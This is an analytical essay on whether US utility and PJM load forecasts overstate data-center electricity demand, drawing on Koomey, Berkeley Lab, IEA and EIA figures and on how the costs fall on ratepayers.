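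The July auction brought in only 525 megawatts of new and upgraded generation, out of 138,318 bought, even though high prices should encourage companies to build plants. PJM held the auction less than two years before the capacity was needed, too late for anyone to start a large plant. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, adds that uncertainty about data-center growth and about PJM's own rules discourages investment in new supply. Most of the auction money goes to owners of existing plants, so they gain more from a high forecast than the wires utilities do.

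Some analysts blame PJM more than data centers. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, estimate that errors in PJM's planning model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing model of the grid.

Bowring wants data centers to bring their own power supply or buy it in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, so that other customers don't pay for capacity that data centers never use. In November 2026, he and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM has proposed a special auction to fill the shortage but acknowledges that the plan depends on states protecting households from the cost (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

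### Would Koomey's remedy work?

Koomey wants data centers to pay the full cost of serving them. He told St. John that they now get subsidies "from the states and the utilities and from their customers' rates". On Latitude Media's podcast, he named Dominion as a model for the upfront payments and take-or-pay contracts he favors, because it had dealt with data centers for 10 or 15 years. Dominion has since asked for more protection. From January 2027, customers above 25 megawatts must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of the generation they reserve, according to Utility Dive.

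These contracts are still much shorter than the life of a plant. In *Boom or bust*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Klaus and MacCarthy (2025) point out that utilities are building gas plants that typically run for 30 years to serve customers with 10- or 15-year contracts. Faster depreciation would close the gap. In the example above, recovering the $1 billion over 12 years would raise the first-year charge from $103 million to $153 million and leave no stranded cost.

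Payment up front would protect ratepayers even better, and Klaus and MacCarthy argue that the large technology companies can finance the work more easily than utilities can. But utilities may resist, because regulators normally keep equipment that a customer has paid for out of the rate base, so the utility's shareholders earn no return on it.

Bankruptcy is a harder problem, because a minimum bill protects a utility only if the customer can pay it. Google or Amazon will probably be able to pay in 2040. Smaller firms that rent out AI chips are riskier. CoreWeave, one of the largest of these firms, owes more than $56 billion in data-center leases and gets over 70% of its revenue from Microsoft and NVIDIA. If such a customer failed, collateral would cover the loss only up to the amount posted, and regulators would have to divide the rest between the utility's shareholders and its other customers.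 A cooperative has no outside shareholders to share the loss, and one in northern Virginia expects data centers to account for more than 95% of its energy sales by 2032.

Even a solvent customer with a long contract may not pay for everything built for it. A data center usually pays for its own connection, but the larger lines farther away serve many customers. PJM bills utilities for regional lines under a federally approved formula, and state regulators then divide the bill among households, businesses and industry. Customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers, according to an analysis cited in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026).

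"The full cost" of a shared line also has no single correct value. Suppose that data centers and households each add 100 megawatts to peak load, but data centers use 82 megawatts on average and households use 50. If regulators divide the cost according to peak load, each group pays half. If they divide it according to energy use, data centers pay 62%. Ari Peskoe, also of Harvard Law School, told Roberts that each group argues for the method that suits it. Some data centers avoid the standard rates through special contracts. Martin found no case in which regulators had refused a utility's request to keep the terms secret, so outsiders cannot check whether those data centers pay their share.

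### The cost of building too little

Koomey's critics worry more that utilities will underestimate demand. A utility that does so may have to turn away new employers, keep old, dirty plants running, or cut off customers. In August 2020, nearly half a million Californians lost power during a heat wave that pushed demand above the planners' targets. Tsuchida and colleagues think that underestimating demand is now the worse error, and that long waits for equipment justify planning for extra supply. Their case rests largely on climate policy, because a shortage would delay the switch to electric cars and heating. That argument is weaker for a data center that could be built in another state.

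Vincent Sorgi, the chief executive of the Pennsylvania utility company PPL, said in late 2025 that the near-term risk of building too many power plants "simply does not exist". PPL says that financial commitments back the projects in its forecast. PJM's July 2026 auction secured 6,831 megawatts less than the reliability target, which seems to support Sorgi, but the target depends on the disputed forecast. At PJM's ratio of required capacity to peak load, a forecast about 4% too high would account for the entire shortfall.

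The harm from a shortage also depends on who loses power first. PJM has proposed that large customers who do not bring their own supply cut their use in emergencies. If data centers accept that condition, underestimating their demand would mainly hurt the data centers themselves. Without it, households share the risk of blackouts, and the argument for building early is much stronger.

### When new load lowers bills

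New customers can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to supply 10 terawatt-hours, an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds one terawatt-hour. If serving it costs $80 million, the average falls to 9.8 cents, because the new customer helps pay for existing wires and plants. If serving it costs $130 million, because the utility has to build more, the average rises to 10.3 cents. Other customers can avoid the increase if regulators charge the data center the full $130 million.

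From 2019 to 2024, states with faster load growth generally had smaller electricity price increases, and some had declines after inflation, according to a review by Rivera Rivota and colleagues that Google's philanthropic arm supported. They also cite a four-state study that found a typical 100-megawatt data center paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve.

Klaus and MacCarthy doubt that this will last, because utilities had spare capacity in those years and are now running out. Ryan Hledik, one of the researchers behind the 2019–2024 finding, has agreed that new construction could raise other customers' rates.

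In 2025 average residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, after roughly matching it for the previous five years. Prices also rose in real terms in Virginia and Texas, where they had been falling. Storm repairs, wildfire protection, aging wires and natural gas prices all contributed, so the national increase is weak evidence that data centers raised prices. The evidence is stronger in PJM, where the capacity charges can be traced to the forecast. In Philadelphia, the utility PECO attributed a rise in bills to an increase in wholesale prices, and data-center demand was the largest cause of that increase.

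## What measured demand shows about the forecasts

Every year, US utilities and grid operators file Form 714 with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, reporting their load forecasts and how much electricity they generated. Koomey and colleagues used these filings to compare old forecasts with what happened. Their sample of seven regional grid operators (including PJM and ERCOT) and seven individual utilities and federal power agencies covered about three-quarters of US generation in 2023.

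Generation in the sample rose slowly from 2009 to 2023, and the forecasts usually exceeded it. The 2023 forecasts projected much faster growth than earlier ones, with a combined increase of 26% by 2033, or about 2.4% a year. PJM expected about 30% (2.7% a year) and Georgia Power about 75% (5.8% a year). Koomey and colleagues plotted the old forecasts without calculating an average error, so a regulator can't use their study to work out how much to subtract from a new one.

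A Berkeley Lab review, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), found the same tendency in the forecasts that 12 western utilities made in the mid-2000s. Most overestimated the growth of both energy and peak load, largely because they expected too much economic growth. (The 2008 recession came soon afterwards.)

Neither study tests Koomey's explanation for today's forecasts. The western utilities misjudged the economy, not the intentions of data-center developers. Growth in demand had also been slowing for decades, and forecasts that extend a past trend will be too high when growth slows and too low when it speeds up.

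An earlier report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that factors other than load growth may drive what utilities buy, so the accuracy of a forecast may matter less than people think. That would weaken Koomey's argument that high forecasts lead to wasted spending. But the utilities in that report weren't planning for single customers that use as much power as a small city.

### Growth since 2023

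By Koomey's count, US electricity use grew by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, a total of 4.6%. At the pace of the 2023 forecasts, it would have grown by 4.9% over the two years. The International Energy Agency's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* gives slightly different figures of 2.8% for 2024 and 2.1% for 2025, a total of 5.0%.

So far, the 2023 forecasts have been about right, even though they departed sharply from earlier ones. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover only part of the country, and two years is a short test of a ten-year forecast. A hot summer in 2024 and a cold winter in 2025 also raised demand. But growth has continued, and the November 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecast that generation would rise by 2.7% that year and by 1.2% in 2027.

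Data centers accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data-center use at 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, and estimates that it rose by 22% in 2025. That increase of about 42 terawatt-hours is 43% of national growth by Koomey's figures and 49% by the IEA's. It added about one percentage point to national growth. Koomey had told Kann that a doubling by 2030 would add the same amount each year.

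His 2025 report was less accurate about where growth would come from. To build a deliberately high case, Koomey and colleagues added EPRI's largest data-center projection to a scenario with rapid growth in electric vehicles and heating. In that case, data centers still accounted for only 25% of the growth in electricity demand from 2020 to 2030. Their actual share of growth in 2025 was about twice that, partly because other uses have grown much more slowly than the scenario assumed.

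Utilities have since raised their combined forecast for five-year growth in the national summer peak from 38 gigawatts in 2023 to 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025, according to *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads*, a repost of material from Grid Strategies' report. In the 2025 forecasts, national electricity use also grows by 5.7% a year until 2030.

So far, US electricity use is growing more slowly than utilities forecast. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports the EIA's October projection of 2.2% growth for 2026 and 1.6% for 2027. If the EIA is right, electricity use would have to grow by about 8.3% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the level utilities forecast. Some of the gap probably comes from the utilities' implausibly high load factor. Even so, the 2025 forecasts look too high unless growth speeds up sharply.

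Forecasts for a single year have also changed quickly. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) projected in November 2025 that electricity sales would grow by 2.6% in 2026. Two months later, EIA (2026) expected electricity use to grow by only 1%. One percentage point of growth is about 40 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as all US data centers added to demand in 2025.

### Growth in a few regions

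National totals are little help in judging whether Georgia Power or PJM will need the plants they are planning. Koomey's tally shows much faster demand growth in PJM and ERCOT than elsewhere. He told Ohio's manufacturers that, within the state, demand has grown significantly only in AEP Ohio's area. He sees the same pattern across the country, with growth in parts of Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio and none in many other states.

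These data support his claim that rapid growth is local. They don't show that forecasts are too high, because AEP Ohio has to plan for its own customers, including new data centers near Columbus, even though demand is flat elsewhere in the state. Demand has also grown in the part of Ohio where developers requested 30 gigawatts, so at least some of those requests were real.

Another of Koomey's tests now gives a different result. In the 2025 report, he and his colleagues reasoned that if data centers were adding a lot of load, electricity sales to commercial and industrial customers should be rising, but combined sales to the two groups fell slightly in 2023, even after adjustments for weather and rooftop solar. Commercial electricity use, which includes data centers, then grew by 2.9% in 2025, and the EIA expects it to grow another 3.7% in 2026, according to Enerdata. Industrial use grew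 by only 0.7% in 2025.

### Can efficiency catch up again?

Koomey expects growth in data centers' electricity use to slow because it has slowed before. From 2010 to 2018, computing rose sixfold, or 25% a year, but efficiency gains offset almost all of the increase. Computing per kilowatt-hour improved by about 24% a year.

US data-center electricity use rose 22% in 2025. If efficiency were still improving by 24% a year, computing would have grown by about 51%. To offset that growth, efficiency would have to improve twice as fast as it did in the 2010s. Smith and colleagues find that newer chips do more computing per unit of energy, but that demand has more than canceled out the savings.

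One source of past savings has also nearly run out. Smith and colleagues estimate that cooling and other building systems in an AI data center use only about 14.5 units of electricity for every 100 that the computers use. Eliminating that overhead would cut the building's electricity use by about 13%. This supports Kann's objection that the industry could move to efficient buildings only once.

The larger savings would have to come from chips, software and algorithms. The 2025 report gives the example of multiplying two matrices, a calculation that programmers and chip designers could speed up by a factor of 60,000. But that example started from a slow, untuned program, and AI companies already tune this operation heavily. Koomey told Kann that the director of Berkeley Lab rejected plans for a 40-megawatt supercomputer because the lab didn't have the power. The designers came back with one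 that used 16 or 18 megawatts. Koomey expects power shortages to push AI companies toward more efficient designs too.

Koomey has also acknowledged that the number of transistors on a chip is growing more slowly. In an October 2026 talk, he presented data showing that it no longer doubles every two years. He said other improvements are possible but will require changes in technology, organization and business models.

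Data-center electricity use worldwide grew by about 16% a year from 2000 to 2005, before the industry turned to efficiency. Koomey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that growth at that rate or faster was unlikely to last very long. So far, growth has not slowed. Worldwide use rose by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That is close to the 18% a year that the IEA had projected for 2022 to 2026, a projection that Koomey and colleagues had treated warily in their report. In the US, Smith and colleagues' main projection is for growth of 21% a year from 2026 to 2030.

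### DeepSeek and the rebound argument

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that reportedly cost much less to develop than similar American models and ran more efficiently. Shares in some power companies fell. Koomey and colleagues added a note to their forthcoming report saying that such innovations could make AI's future electricity use substantially lower than previously expected.

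Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the standard reply, the Jevons paradox, which holds that when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Economists call the extra use a rebound. Koomey told Latitude Media that rebounds are usually small, around 10% to 20%. The owner of a more efficient car drives a little more, but not enough to burn all the fuel saved. In late 2026 Koomey was still calling the paradox "fallacious".

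His argument works well for energy savings alone. Suppose electricity makes up a fifth of the cost of computing and a new chip halves the electricity needed. Computing becomes 10% cheaper. Total electricity use would return to its old level only if that 10% price cut led customers to buy twice as much computing.

DeepSeek's method differs because it reduces the number of computations, which saves on chips and buildings as well as electricity. If an answer takes a tenth of the computing, its cost could fall by up to 90%, and customers might well ask for more than ten times as many answers. Koomey and colleagues accept part of this in their 2025 report. They write that people adopt more of a technology mainly because it gets cheaper, rather than because it becomes more energy-efficient. Grid planners have to supply the same power in either case. Koomey and colleagues also acknowledge that AI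 researchers had used all their efficiency gains to make models more powerful, so electricity use rose anyway.

Koomey's better point is that demand for any product eventually levels off, and how soon depends on what the product is worth to buyers. DeepSeek's release doesn't show how soon that will happen. Data-center electricity use kept rising afterward, but nobody knows how much it would have risen without improvements like DeepSeek's.

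### His doubts about demand for AI

Koomey gave Kann three reasons to doubt that demand for AI would keep growing. AI systems made errors, such as advising people to eat rocks, and he wasn't sure that larger models would fix this. Companies might be legally liable for what their AI agents did. And OpenAI was losing so much money that he saw no obvious way for it to become profitable without many more customers and higher prices.

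AI has become far more capable since early 2025, and many more people use it. Errors and liability haven't stopped companies from adopting it. Smith and colleagues estimate that about 65% of the power used by AI servers in 2024 went to running finished models rather than training new ones, and they expect this share to reach about 80% by 2030. Much of the growth in load therefore depends on people using AI.

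It is still unclear how much customers will pay. The IEA reports that five large technology companies raised their capital spending to more than $400 billion in 2025 and were set to raise it another 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. This spending reflects what the companies expect to earn and doesn't measure what customers have paid. Koomey raised his doubts as open questions and didn't predict a collapse. These doubts haven't held back growth so far, but they still matter for a power plant that opens in 2030 and needs customers for decades.

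### Estimates from chips and estimates from requests

Forecasters can estimate future data-center load from developers' requests for power or from sales of computing equipment. Smith and colleagues use equipment sales. They start with market researchers' figures for past and expected shipments of servers and AI chips, and assume that a server with AI chips lasts about five years, which gives the number running in any year. They then estimate how much power each server draws:

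average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

Utilization is the work a server does over the year as a share of the most it could do. Adding the electricity used by storage, networking and cooling to that used by servers gives total data-center electricity use.

The update's main projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Koomey did not work on the update, but he co-wrote the lab's 2024 report, which gave a range of 6.7% to 12% for 2028. The new range is higher mainly because it is for 2030 instead of 2028. For 2028, the update projects 464 terawatt-hours, in the middle of the old range.

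BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 has been much less stable, more than doubling between April 2025 and July 2026. The contrast is consistent with Koomey's limit of a few years for forecasts, though a comparison of two organizations with different methods is weak evidence.

Koomey's expectation that growth would probably level out after one more doubling looks weaker. In Smith and colleagues' main projection, electricity use doubles from its 2025 level by about 2028 and keeps growing quickly. Even their lowest estimate for 2030, 521 terawatt-hours, is more than double the 2025 figure of about 234.

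Estimates based on equipment have large uncertainties of their own. Little reliable data exists on how hard commercial AI servers work. If the servers that answer users' queries have a utilization of 30% instead of 20%, and AI servers draw 30% of their rated power when idle instead of 20%, the 2030 estimate rises to 782 terawatt-hours with exactly the same machines. (The lower idle figure comes from a measurement study that Koomey co-wrote.)

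Future shipments are uncertain too, because chip makers' orders reach only six months to two years ahead. The market researchers recently cut their forecast of 2030 chip shipments by as much as half but raised their revenue forecast, because they now expect fewer but more powerful chips. Koomey's complaint about forecasts that rely on NVIDIA's business plan therefore applies in part to Berkeley Lab's method, including as used in the report he co-wrote. He defends that report on the grounds that outsiders can at least reproduce its calculations.

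The IEA used a similar method in 2025 and projected only about 430 terawatt-hours for US data centers in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile because the IEA expects total US electricity use to grow by a little more than 420 terawatt-hours from 2025 to 2030, while Smith and colleagues' main projection has data centers alone adding about 415.

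Even this high projection is below what utilities expect. An extra 415 terawatt-hours a year is an average draw of about 47 gigawatts. At the 82% load factor Dominion measured, it would add about 58 gigawatts to peak load, compared with the roughly 90 gigawatts of data-center growth in the utilities' 2025 forecasts. The top of Smith and colleagues' range would add about 85 gigawatts. Their main projection would match the utilities' figure only if the load factor were as low as 53%. This is good evidence for Koomey's claim that the combined forecasts are too high, and it comes from researchers who expect much faster growth than he does.

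But Georgia Power can't tell from chip shipments how many of those chips will run in Georgia, so utilities still need requests to decide where to build. Those requests can be wrong about timing even when the projects are real. RMI reports that large projects due in Texas from 2022 to 2024 were about 220 days late on average. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the data-center projects expected by 2026 might not be running by the end of the year.
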